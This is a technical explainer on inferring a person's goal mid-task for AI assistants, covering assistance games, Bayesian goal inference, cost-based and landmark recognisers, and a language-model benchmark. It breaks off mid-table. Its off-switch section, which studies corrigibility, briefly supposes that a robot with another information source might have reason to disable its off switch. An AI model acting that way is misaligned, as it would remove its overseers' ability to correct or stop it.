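# Inferring a person's goal mid-action: plan recognition and learned predictors in AI assistance

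## What an assistance game needs to know about a person's goal

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from some of their actions. Plan recognition also infers the steps they mean to take. Both are useful for building software and robot assistants because help is worth most while a task is still under way. Suppose a person in a kitchen has taken flour and eggs from one shelf and is walking to another. A robot nearby could fetch the butter, switch on the oven or keep out of the way. Which of these helps depends on the dish, which the person has not named. Guessing now risks heating the oven unnecessarily, but by the time the dish is obvious, the robot will have little left to do.

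AI safety research models this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Proponents see this as a way to build safe assistants, since a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to watch them, ask them and let them correct it. This assumes that the assistant can hold a sound probability distribution over the person's possible goals, which the theory mostly takes as given. Whether plan recognition can supply that distribution depends on what the game requires.

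### The game and its single-player form

The model has two sources. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that watches a user whose goal it cannot see, and called the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the user into a second player. In their notation the game is a tuple:

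M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after both act. Θ is the set of possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which represents what the person wants, such as the dish in the kitchen example. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ, and both players receive the same reward. The starting state and θ are drawn from the distribution P₀, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players know P₀ and see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees θ.

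The two papers model the person differently. Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, with a fixed policy π(a | s, g) that gives the probability of action a in state s under goal g and "need not be optimal in any sense". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person choose a policy too, which gives the person a reason to teach the robot. They proved that the best pair of policies needs no history beyond the current state and the robot's belief, meaning its current probabilities over θ. But the theorem assumes that the person and the robot settle on their policies together beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming a person in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

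A designer cannot program the person but can assume how the person behaves. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the human policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is the same problem as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, a single agent cannot see part of the state and has to act on probabilities over it. To build one here, the designer adds θ to the state as a component that the assistant cannot see and that stays constant through the task. The designer then treats the person as part of the world, responding to each state according to the assumed policy, so every action the person takes is an observation that gives evidence about θ. Fern and colleagues describe the result as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, all with the same states,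 where the assistant starts in one of them without knowing which.

The single-player form is still hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues proved it PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, even when no action in the world has a random effect. So they split their assistant in two. One component updates the probabilities over goals, and the other scores each action by its value under every goal, weighted by those probabilities:

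H(s, a) = Σ P(g) · Q(s, a, g), summed over the goals g

Here Q(s, a, g) is the expected value of taking action a and then helping as well as possible with goal g. A recogniser is any program that turns observed actions into a ranking of goals or probabilities over them. One that produces probabilities could replace the first component. A weakness of the score is that it is calculated as if all doubt about the goal would vanish after one step, so an action earns no credit for what it might reveal.

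*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the person's goal may change every round. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

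The probabilities an assistant assigns to possible goals affect how it acts even before the person has done anything informative. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistant that learns nothing about the goal until a random moment, when the person states it in full. Until then, its best policy balances the average reward over the possible goals against its ability to pursue a range of them later. If its probabilities were wrong, it would preserve its ability to pursue the wrong goals.

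### What a recogniser has to supply

Let P(g) be the probability of goal g before the latest action. When the person takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(g | a, s) = P(g) · π(a | s, g) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose pancakes and an omelette start out equally likely, and the person reaches for flour with probability 0.6 when making pancakes and 0.05 when making an omelette. Once the person reaches for flour, the probability of pancakes is 0.6 / 0.65, or 92%. An assistant that sees a change of state but not the action behind it can sum over the actions that might have caused it, weighting each by its probability.

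The term π(a | s, g) is the human model, the assumption about how a person with a given goal chooses actions. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g)), summed over the available actions a′

In this formula, Q is the value of taking the action and then pursuing g as well as possible, for a person acting alone. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best ones. If one action is worth one unit more than another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. Computing Q requires planning, because it depends on how well the person could still do on each goal after each action.

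Assuming a higher β can make inference worse. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot assumed its teacher to be, and the robot did best at an intermediate value. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour it could not distinguish between the many goals that led to the same predicted path. Fern and colleagues used the Boltzmann model as a starting guess and adjusted it towards each user's habits as the user acted.

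The quality of the inference depends first on the goal set, the list of goals the recogniser considers possible. The set has to contain the true goal, because Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed actions, so a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero. Fern and colleagues give their assistant the set in advance. They found it unclear how an assistant could learn one, since goals, unlike states and actions, can't be observed directly. But they thought a designer could often write an incomplete list that still allowed useful help.

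The model of the human also has to match how the person behaves. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues warn that goal inference can fail when people do not act in the noisily rational way assumed by the model. In their example, a robot wrongly concludes that a person wants door B. In their alternative, the robot opens the doors that give the person more options, without inferring a goal. People may also act in order to be understood, which a model of someone working alone does not account for.

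A robot's initial belief about a person's goal can be so wrong that even a perfectly rational person cannot correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. With two blocks in place, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side next, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side. A rational builder working alone would do that with probability 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the other, so a robot that gave the true goal probability b now gives it 2b / (1 + b). If b was 25%, it rises to 40%, which is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. If the person had put the block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever this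 robot starts by giving the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, the person cannot prevent it from completing that shape.

Starting probabilities therefore matter, and so does calibration. A recogniser is calibrated if the goals it gives a 90% probability turn out to be the true ones 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Bayes' rule can preserve calibration, but it can't correct a miscalibrated prior. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) states that when a human is unsure of the assistant's policy, the human's updated belief is calibrated if the prior was. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's belief about a human, provided the assistant's model of the human is also right.

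The robot also has to update its belief about the person's goal in time to act on it. A person crossing a kitchen reaches the next shelf within a few seconds, and an update after that is too late to affect whether the robot opens the door.

### Calibration and the off switch

A miscalibrated recogniser can cause worse problems than a wasted trip to the shelf. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person, where the person knows U and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off,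 and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer, and a robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person. For people who make mistakes, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage Δ of waiting over the next best option:

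Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answers track U closely. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar result, that when the person has bounded rationality, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. It concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

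In practice, the uncertainty would come from the recogniser. Suppose an action is worth +1 under the likely goal and −5 under the only other one, and the person, if asked, permits it only if the likely goal is correct. If the assistant gives the likely goal probability p, acting has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p) and asking has one of p. The off-switch game has no penalty for asking. Real interruptions do, and the last column sets it at 0.1.

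| Belief in the likely goal | Act at once | Ask, free | Ask, at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 98% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

If asking carries no penalty, it is the best option at every belief short of certainty. With a penalty of 0.1, the assistant stops asking above 98%, which is right if the recogniser's probabilities are accurate. If the recogniser reports 99% but is right only 90% of the time, the assistant acts without asking and averages 0.40, when asking would have averaged 0.80. One time in ten, it takes the action worth −5. Underconfidence does much less harm here. If the recogniser reports 90% when the true figure is 99%, the assistant asks a needless question and loses 0.05. Unreliable answers also weaken the case for asking. If the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, even a question with no penalty is worth slightly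 less than acting at 99% belief (0.938 against 0.94).

An assistant can be too uncertain about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy signal of the person's preference. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an under-confident one is ineffective. One limitation they name is that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective in their game. A robot with another source, such as a goal recogniser, might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it can from that source and decide afterwards.

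### Recognisers that plan and recognisers that learn

Much work on goal recognition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Ramírez and Geffner in 2009. A planning task consists of states, actions with costs, a rule for what each action does, an initial state and a goal. A goal recognition task replaces the single goal with a set of possible goals, one of them true, and adds a sequence of observations, which may have gaps. Some recognisers run a full planner on each possible goal. Others use estimates that take less computation, for instance by counting landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. The definition does not require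 probabilities, but an assistance game needs them, so a recogniser that returns only a ranking is not enough.

A planner needs a description of the world, and the standard language for this is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. A PDDL description lists the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them, each with preconditions and effects. The preconditions for taking flour from a shelf might be that the person is at the shelf and its door is open, and the effects might be that the person holds the flour and it is no longer on the shelf. A second part gives the initial facts and the goal, so a recogniser can change the goal without changing anything else. Someone has to write the whole description, and the recogniser cannot reason about anything they leave out.

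A learned intent predictor is a neural network, sometimes a language or vision-language model, that predicts a goal directly from behaviour without searching for plans. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards and the person's actions in a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for a program to apply Bayes' rule to each one. Training examples largely replace the hand-written description. The network's probabilities depend on those examples, and it may assign a high probability to the wrong goal when a person behaves unlike anyone in them.

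### Measures

Accuracy usually means the share of problems in which the recogniser ranks the true goal first. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the word for the share of all candidate goals that the recogniser correctly labels as true or false, so their figures can't be compared with accuracy in the usual sense. Because every correctly rejected goal counts as a success, a recogniser that always picks a single wrong goal from ten candidates still labels eight of them correctly and scores 80%.

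Precision is the share of the goals a recogniser picks that are true. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a landmark-based recogniser on five different plans for each goal, and counted it as correct only if it was correct on all five. When it saw only 10% of the actions, its accuracy, as they define it, was 76% and its precision was 13%.

Spread is the average number of goals that a recogniser returns as tied for most likely. A high spread can identify a recogniser that scores well by returning many goals, since one that returned every candidate would always include the true goal. The landmark-based recogniser had a spread of 1.47 with 10% of the actions visible and 1.08 with 70%.

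An assistance game depends more directly on the probability assigned to the true goal than on its rank, because the assistant uses that probability to weigh its actions. Two recognisers may both rank the true goal first, one at 51% and the other at 99%. With the payoffs in the table and a penalty for asking, the assistant would ask at 51% and act at 99%. A high average probability on the true goal does not show that a recogniser is calibrated. That requires comparing the probabilities it assigns to goals with how often those goals turn out to be correct.

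Observation lag is how much of the behaviour a recogniser must observe before it ranks the true goal first, counted in actions or as a fraction of the task. A recogniser that ranks the true goal first only at the last action may score well on complete records and still be useless to an assistant.

Compute time is how long a recogniser takes to update after a new observation. Some published figures also include other processing. Fern and colleagues, for example, timed all the assistant's processing for each action, including choosing how to help. In their door-opening game with simulated users, an assistant without look-ahead search took 0.03 seconds per action and saved users 54% of their actions. The most thorough search they tried took 2.6 seconds per action and saved 62%.

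## Recognising a goal by comparing the costs of plans

To update its belief, an assistant has to estimate how likely a person's actions would be under each possible goal. One way is to compare the costs of plans. If fetching flour is part of the lowest-cost plan for making pancakes but would be a detour for someone making an omelette, a person who fetches flour is probably making pancakes. A planner can calculate these costs from a description of the available actions, so nobody has to list the ways of making pancakes in advance.

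### From plan libraries to planners

Older recognisers depended on such a list. In the approach associated with Henry Kautz and James Allen's 1986 work, a recogniser has a plan library, which records known ways of achieving each goal. It searches the library for entries that match the observed actions. Kautz later described the recogniser's knowledge as an event hierarchy, a set of logical statements about how types of events relate. A hierarchy for a kitchen might include the statements that making pancakes is a kind of cooking and that mixing batter is a step in making pancakes.

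A recogniser that relies on a plan library cannot identify a plan missing from that library. It also has trouble with people who pursue two goals at once, such as making pancakes and coffee. Two separate recipes do not specify what each action requires and changes, which determines whether someone can interleave them. A planner has this information and can treat "pancakes and coffee" as one goal with two parts.

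In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. Their recogniser keeps a goal if at least one of the cheapest plans for it contains the observed actions in the order they were seen, possibly with others in between. Standard planners have no way to require particular actions, so they rewrote the planning problem. They gave each observed action a marker that becomes true only if the action occurs after all the earlier observed ones. Adding the markers to the goal forces the planner to find a plan that contains the observed actions in order. If this plan costs no more than the cheapest plan without the markers, the recogniser keeps the goal.

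In one of their examples, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees it take T off A, take R off E and later pick up T. Each word takes at least 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes all three actions, so the recogniser excludes the other two words. The planning approach also covers the older approach, which uses plan libraries. Ramírez and Geffner (2016) showed how to translate a plan library into a planning problem in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*.

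The 2009 recogniser doesn't give the probabilities an assistance game needs, and it is too strict. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that crosses an 11-by-11 grid on a slightly roundabout path. That path doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of the six possible goals, so the 2009 method excludes all six, including the true one.

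### The cost difference

The 2010 method keeps every goal and measures how well it explains the observations. For each goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs determines the likelihood:

Δ = cost(G, fitting O) − cost(G, not fitting O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

If Δ is negative, reaching G without the observed actions has a higher cost than reaching it with them, so a person pursuing G is likely to take them. If Δ is positive, the actions raise the cost of reaching G and are therefore unlikely. At zero the likelihood is one half. The formula follows from applying the Boltzmann-rational model to whole plans instead of single actions. The odds of a plan that includes the observed actions against one that does not are then exp(−β · Δ), and the two probabilities sum to 1.

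Suppose β is 1 and two goals, A and B, start out equally likely. A plan for A costs 10 if it includes the observed actions and 12 if it doesn't, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood is about 0.88. A plan for B costs 14 with those actions and 10 without them, so Δ is 4 and the likelihood is about 0.02. Dividing A's likelihood by the sum of the two gives A a probability of about 98%.

That figure depends on β. A's probability is 86% with β at 0.5 and more than 99.9% with β at 2. When the goals start out equally likely, changing β never changes their order, so a recogniser can rank goals perfectly even if its β makes the probabilities far too high or too low. With the payoffs used earlier and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, an assistant would ask at 86% and act at 99.9%.

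The comparison with plans that do not fit the observations favours goals that make the observed actions more likely. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is upwards. One goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up first is consistent with a shortest route to any of them. But any route to the goal directly above that does not start with this move is longer, while the other two goals have equally short routes that begin sideways. The goal directly above therefore gets the highest probability.

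The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and ignores how many plans share that cost. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans tied for the lowest cost, one of which fits the observations. If the person is equally likely to choose any of the four, the likelihood should be 25%, but the formula gives 50%. This error can miscalibrate the probabilities even if the costs and β are right.

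### Accuracy and running times in 2010

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six simulated tasks. In Block Words, the recogniser had to identify which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. The other tasks involved moving keys through a grid with locked cells, attacking computer servers, delivering packages, moving around a campus and preparing a meal. The table gives averages over 15 problems per task, with half of the agent's actions visible. The optimal planner finds the lowest-cost plans, while the greedy one stops at the first plan it finds. "True goal on top" includes ties.

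| Task | Average number of goals | Optimal planner: seconds | Optimal planner: true goal on top | Greedy planner: seconds | Greedy planner: true goal on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words | 20 | 1,423 | 100% | 53 | 54% |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 203 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Server attacks | 15 | 104 | 100% | 4.4 | 100% |
| Package delivery | 10 | 813 | 100% | 5.4 | 100% |
| Campus | 2 | 1.1 | 100% | 0.8 | 80% |
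| Kitchen | 3 | 219 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |

These times come from 2010 planners running on a 2.33 GHz machine. The greedy planner was much faster and usually as accurate, but it did badly on Block Words. When only 10% of the actions were visible, it never ranked the true word first. The optimal planner always ranked the true word first, but with an average spread of 6, meaning that it had narrowed the 20 words down to about six.

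These results are weak evidence of how well the method would help people mid-task. Planners generated all the behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner also sampled the visible actions from complete plans, so even a small sample could include a revealing action from near the end, while an assistant sees only the beginning. The test did not measure calibration.

### Planning again after every action

The method needs two planner calls per goal. Each new observed action changes both planning problems, so the recogniser has to repeat all the calls. With 20 goals and 10 observed actions, this takes 400 calls. At the greedy planner's speed on Block Words, updating after each action would take about 53 seconds, which is far too long for a robot helping someone who is crossing a kitchen.

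Online mirroring reduces this work. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, first plan one ideal route to each goal. After each observation, their program plans a new route from the person's current position to each goal and joins it to the path so far. It scores each goal by dividing the cost of the ideal route by the cost of the combined route, then scales the scores so that they add up to 1. The method doesn't need plans that avoid the observations, which motion planners for continuous spaces could not produce. The example with 20 goals and 10 actions takes 220 planner calls.

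Two shortcuts can reduce the number of calls further. The program can keep its old routes while the person stays closest to the one for the leading goal. If it never replans, it needs only the initial 20 calls, but it may misjudge a person who takes a different route of equal cost. It can also permanently remove a goal when the person turns away from it by more than a set angle. Vered and Kaminka call this risky because the removed goal may be the true one. *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* combines mirroring with landmarks so that fewer goals need planning.

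Masters and Sardina simplified the cost difference for navigation in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017). They subtract the lowest cost of any route to the goal, instead of the lowest cost of a route that avoids the observations. A program can calculate the lowest cost of any route once for each goal and store it. They proved that the two differences are equal unless every lowest-cost route to the goal includes the observations, as with the goal directly above the agent. In maps of connected rooms, the original formula took roughly 5 to 14 times as long as the simpler one.

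They also argue that the original formula fails when only one route to a goal exists, because the cost of avoiding the observations is then infinite and their program could not scale the probabilities. But this is a problem of arithmetic, since the form given above gives a likelihood of 1 in that case.

Masters and Sardina's fastest formula uses only the person's starting point and current location. For each goal, it takes the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current location and subtracts the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If the possible starting points and goals are known, a program can calculate all the answers beforehand and look them up when needed. The formula always ranks the goals in the same order as their other formula, but the probabilities can differ. When people in the room maps took indirect routes, the probabilities exactly matched the original ones in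 only 24% to 37% of problems, depending on which part of the route was visible.

The example with goals A and B shows how far apart the formulas can be. Suppose the goals are destinations and the person has spent 4 so far, leaving 6 to reach A or 10 to reach B. The cheapest route from the start to either costs 10. With β at 1 where the formula uses it, the results are:

| What the recogniser compares | A | B |
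|---|---|---|
| Cost with the observations minus cost without them (Ramírez and Geffner) | 98% | 2% |
| Cost with the observations minus cheapest cost (Masters and Sardina) | 97% | 3% |
| Cost from here minus cheapest cost from the start (Masters and Sardina) | 66% | 34% |
| Cheapest cost divided by cost with the observations (Vered and Kaminka) | 58% | 42% |

All four rank A first, but an assistant would act on only two of them. With the earlier payoffs and a penalty of 0.2 for asking, it should act when A's probability is above 96%, so it would act in the top two rows and ask in the bottom two.

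Goal recognition can help a planner search, and faster planners would speed up all the methods that plan. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) treat each unfinished plan as a series of observed actions and estimate how likely it is to be heading for the goal. In their basic model, this probability is the share of known continuations that reach the goal, weighted by how plausible each one is. They proved that a planner guided by this probability, with ties broken in favour of longer plans, needs no more search steps than the number of actions in the longest known plan. A planner that already had such plans wouldn't need to search, so they derived two estimates that it can compute efficiently without them. These estimates improved some of the best planners on standard benchmarks.

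### People who do not know where things are

The cost-difference method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the person knows the initial state. Under these assumptions, someone who searches three cupboards for flour would seem to be wasting effort. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, dropped both assumptions by modelling the person as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

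In one example, a man wants item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Item A is probably in drawer 1 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is most likely in drawer 2 and has a 10% chance of being in drawer 1. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item 20% of the time. An observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The most likely explanation is that he wanted A, missed it in drawer 1, didn't find it in drawer 2 and went back. The recogniser assigns a probability of 53% to A, 31% to B and 16% to both.

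To calculate this, a planner first works out the expected cost of reaching each goal from each state of knowledge the person might be in. The recogniser then simulates many runs for each goal, in which a person pursues that goal and chooses actions according to the Boltzmann model. The likelihood of the observations under a goal is the share of its runs that contain the observed actions in order. This counts all the ways of reaching a goal, so it avoids the error of considering only the lowest-cost plan. However, if no run for the true goal happens to contain the observed actions, that goal gets a probability of zero.

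In a simulated kitchen with five possible dishes and 10,000 runs per goal, the recogniser ranked the true dish highest 73% of the time when it saw 30% of the actions, and 95% of the time when it saw 70%. Processing one sequence of observations took about 95 seconds, but the runs do not depend on the observations, so a program could simulate them before the person starts cooking.

### Goals made up of smaller tasks

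People often organise their work into tasks and subtasks. For example, making soup includes preparing an onion, which includes picking it up and chopping it. A hierarchical task network describes such tasks and the methods for breaking them down. It resembles a plan library but also specifies what each action requires and changes. In 2018, Daniel Höller and colleagues built a recogniser for these networks that could accept or reject goals but did not assign them probabilities.

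In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) assume that a person breaks a goal down into actions, favouring lower-cost methods, then performs the actions in any order the task allows. The observer sees some of these actions without knowing how much of the plan remains. To estimate a goal's likelihood, the recogniser compares the probability of a plan that fits the observations with the probability of a plan that need not fit them. This takes two planner calls per goal, so the recogniser calculates probabilities for only a few candidate goals, at most five in the experiments.

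The main test was a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals, in which the new recogniser was given the actions from the start, as an assistant would be. After 40% of the actions, it ranked the true meal first in 44% of problems, compared with 33% for Höller and colleagues' older recogniser. After 80% of the actions, the new recogniser did so in 80% of problems and the older one in 92%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test data, which came from planners that minimise cost, because the older recogniser is based on the assumption that people do the same. The new recogniser took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, and the older one took 5.1.

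The limit of five candidates is a more serious problem for an assistance game. After 20% of the actions, the true meal was among the candidates in only 22% of problems. In the other 78%, it effectively had a probability of zero, while the candidates' probabilities still added up to 100%. An assistant that treated these probabilities as accurate would be far too confident early in the task.

Stray actions cause a different kind of error. The older recogniser had correctly identified spaghetti carbonara in one case, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted an action that added milk to a second pot, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted an action that added spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation. In their own model, the true goal keeps some probability after a stray action, but they could not test this fully because they had no planner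 that could insert such actions into a plan. *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* handles missing or noisy observations in non-hierarchical tasks by adding a cost for each one.

### What changes when the observer helps

The cost-difference method makes four main assumptions: the recogniser knows what every action does, the goal set contains the true goal, the person acts nearly optimally and the observer does not intervene. An assistance game keeps the first two, though they might not hold in a real kitchen. But its observer does intervene, which can make a sensible person look far from optimal.

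When a robot opens a door or fetches an ingredient, it changes the cost of every plan that would have used that door or ingredient. A recogniser that still plans from the initial state compares costs that no longer apply. It can correct for this by planning again from the current state and using its latest goal probabilities as the new prior, but this requires more planner calls.

The person's expectations of the robot are harder to handle. Suppose someone making pancakes goes straight to the stove and leaves the robot to fetch the butter. The recogniser assumes the person is working alone, in which case going back for the butter later would cost 4 more than fetching it on the way, so the likelihood under pancakes is about 0.02. If an omelette needs no butter and going straight to the stove doesn't change its cost, the likelihood under omelette is 0.5. With equal priors and β at 1, the recogniser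 gives pancakes a probability of about 3%. The true goal appears less likely as the person relies more on the robot.

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström built a planner that chooses actions from which an observer can easily infer the goal, and found that such plans are generally less efficient. If a person takes a longer route to signal a destination, the cost-difference method can still rank that destination first, provided the detour would add even more cost to a trip to any of the others. But the method doesn't account for the person choosing the route as a signal, so it may give the destination too low a probability.

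To account for expected help, the planner would have to calculate costs for the person and the robot together. Those costs depend on the robot's actions, which depend on its belief about the goal, which is what the recogniser calculates. The single-player form of the assistance game avoids this circularity by fixing the human model in advance. The designer then has to decide how much help the person expects, and modelling the person as working alone in effect sets that amount to zero.

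## Landmark counting against language models on one benchmark

A person can make pancakes in several different orders, but every order includes mixing a batter, so mixing the batter is a landmark of that goal. A recogniser that has a list of each goal's landmarks can count how many the person has reached. This takes far less computation than the cost-difference method, which reruns a planner after every action. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, proposed using this count both on its own to recognise goals and as a filter to discard unlikely goals before a planner runs.

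Language models are another way to avoid planning, since they can predict a goal directly from a description of the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models against landmark counting on the same problems.

### Counting landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes the version that later studies use as a baseline. Finding every landmark of a goal is as hard as planning, so the program looks for only some. It works backwards from the goal: if every action that puts butter in the pan requires holding the butter, holding the butter is a candidate. To check a candidate, the program removes every action that could bring it about and tests whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false. If the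 goal is unreachable even then, the candidate is a landmark. The program does this once for each goal, and it can finish before the person has done anything.

When the program observes an action, it marks every landmark that appears in the action's preconditions or effects, together with any landmarks that must have come earlier. Landmarks that were true at the start also count. The simplest score is a fraction:

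score(G) = landmarks of G reached so far / all landmarks found for G

The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score, or all the tied goals if there is a tie. Once it has the landmarks, the computation grows in proportion to |𝒢| · |O| · |L|, where |𝒢| is the number of possible goals, |O| the number of observed actions and |L| the number of landmarks.

In an example from Pereira and colleagues, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, D is on B, E is on A, and R and S are on the table. An observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D. The table below lists the landmark scores, the same scores scaled to sum to 100%, and the probabilities from the cost-difference method with equal priors and β = 1.

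| Word | Landmarks reached | Score | Scaled score | Cost-difference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 | 60% | 39% | 47% |
| BED | 5 of 10 | 50% | 32% | 47% |
| SAD | 5 of 11 | 45% | 29% | 6% |

Landmark counting ranks RED first, but the two observed actions are no better evidence for RED than for BED. Spelling either word requires taking E off A and putting it on D. RED scores higher because R starts on the table with nothing on it, while B starts underneath D. Four of RED's six landmarks were true before the agent moved. The score measures how close a goal is to completion, not how strongly the observed actions support it. The cost-difference method ties RED with BED and almost rules out SAD, since anyone spelling SAD would have to take E off D again. An assistant that treated scaled landmark scores as probabilities would give SAD far too much weight.

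Pereira and colleagues also tried giving less weight to landmarks that several goals share. A landmark shared by all three words counts a third as much as one that belongs to a single word. This weighting changes the scores to 58% for RED, 42% for BED and 44% for SAD. It makes the recogniser more selective, but the recogniser still counts the landmarks that were true at the start.

They proved that the true goal always ranks first, possibly tied, if the recogniser is given the whole plan and no candidate goal is part of another. There is no such guarantee for part of a plan, which is all an assistant has while its help is still useful. Goals that contain other goals cause a particular problem. For example, if one possible destination lies on the way to another, the nearer one looks more likely until the person walks past it.

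Landmark counting's main advantage is speed. In tests on 15 simulated tasks, it took less than a second per problem, including the time to find the landmarks. The cost-difference method took up to about 1,200 seconds on the same problems, running on a newer planner than the one from 2010.

### Four language models on the same problems

Gusmão and colleagues chose four tasks from a public benchmark of planning problems. In Blocks World, the recogniser must pick the right stack of blocks from about 20 candidates. Campus has two possible goals and plans of about five actions. Driverlog, in which drivers deliver packages by truck, and Dock-Worker Robots, in which cranes and robots move containers, each have about seven possible goals. Plans in Dock-Worker Robots average 52 actions. The recognisers were given 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the actions, with 429 problems at each partial level and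 163 with all the actions.

The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and two smaller models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The test was zero-shot, meaning the models received no worked examples or training for the task. Each prompt contained the PDDL description, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The instructions were to score each goal so that the scores added up to 1, then list the goals tied for the top score, and finally give an explanation.

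Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the returned goals include the true one, and precision is averaged over the problems. The averages below cover all four tasks, though more than half of the problems come from Blocks World.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 50% | Precision, 100% | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
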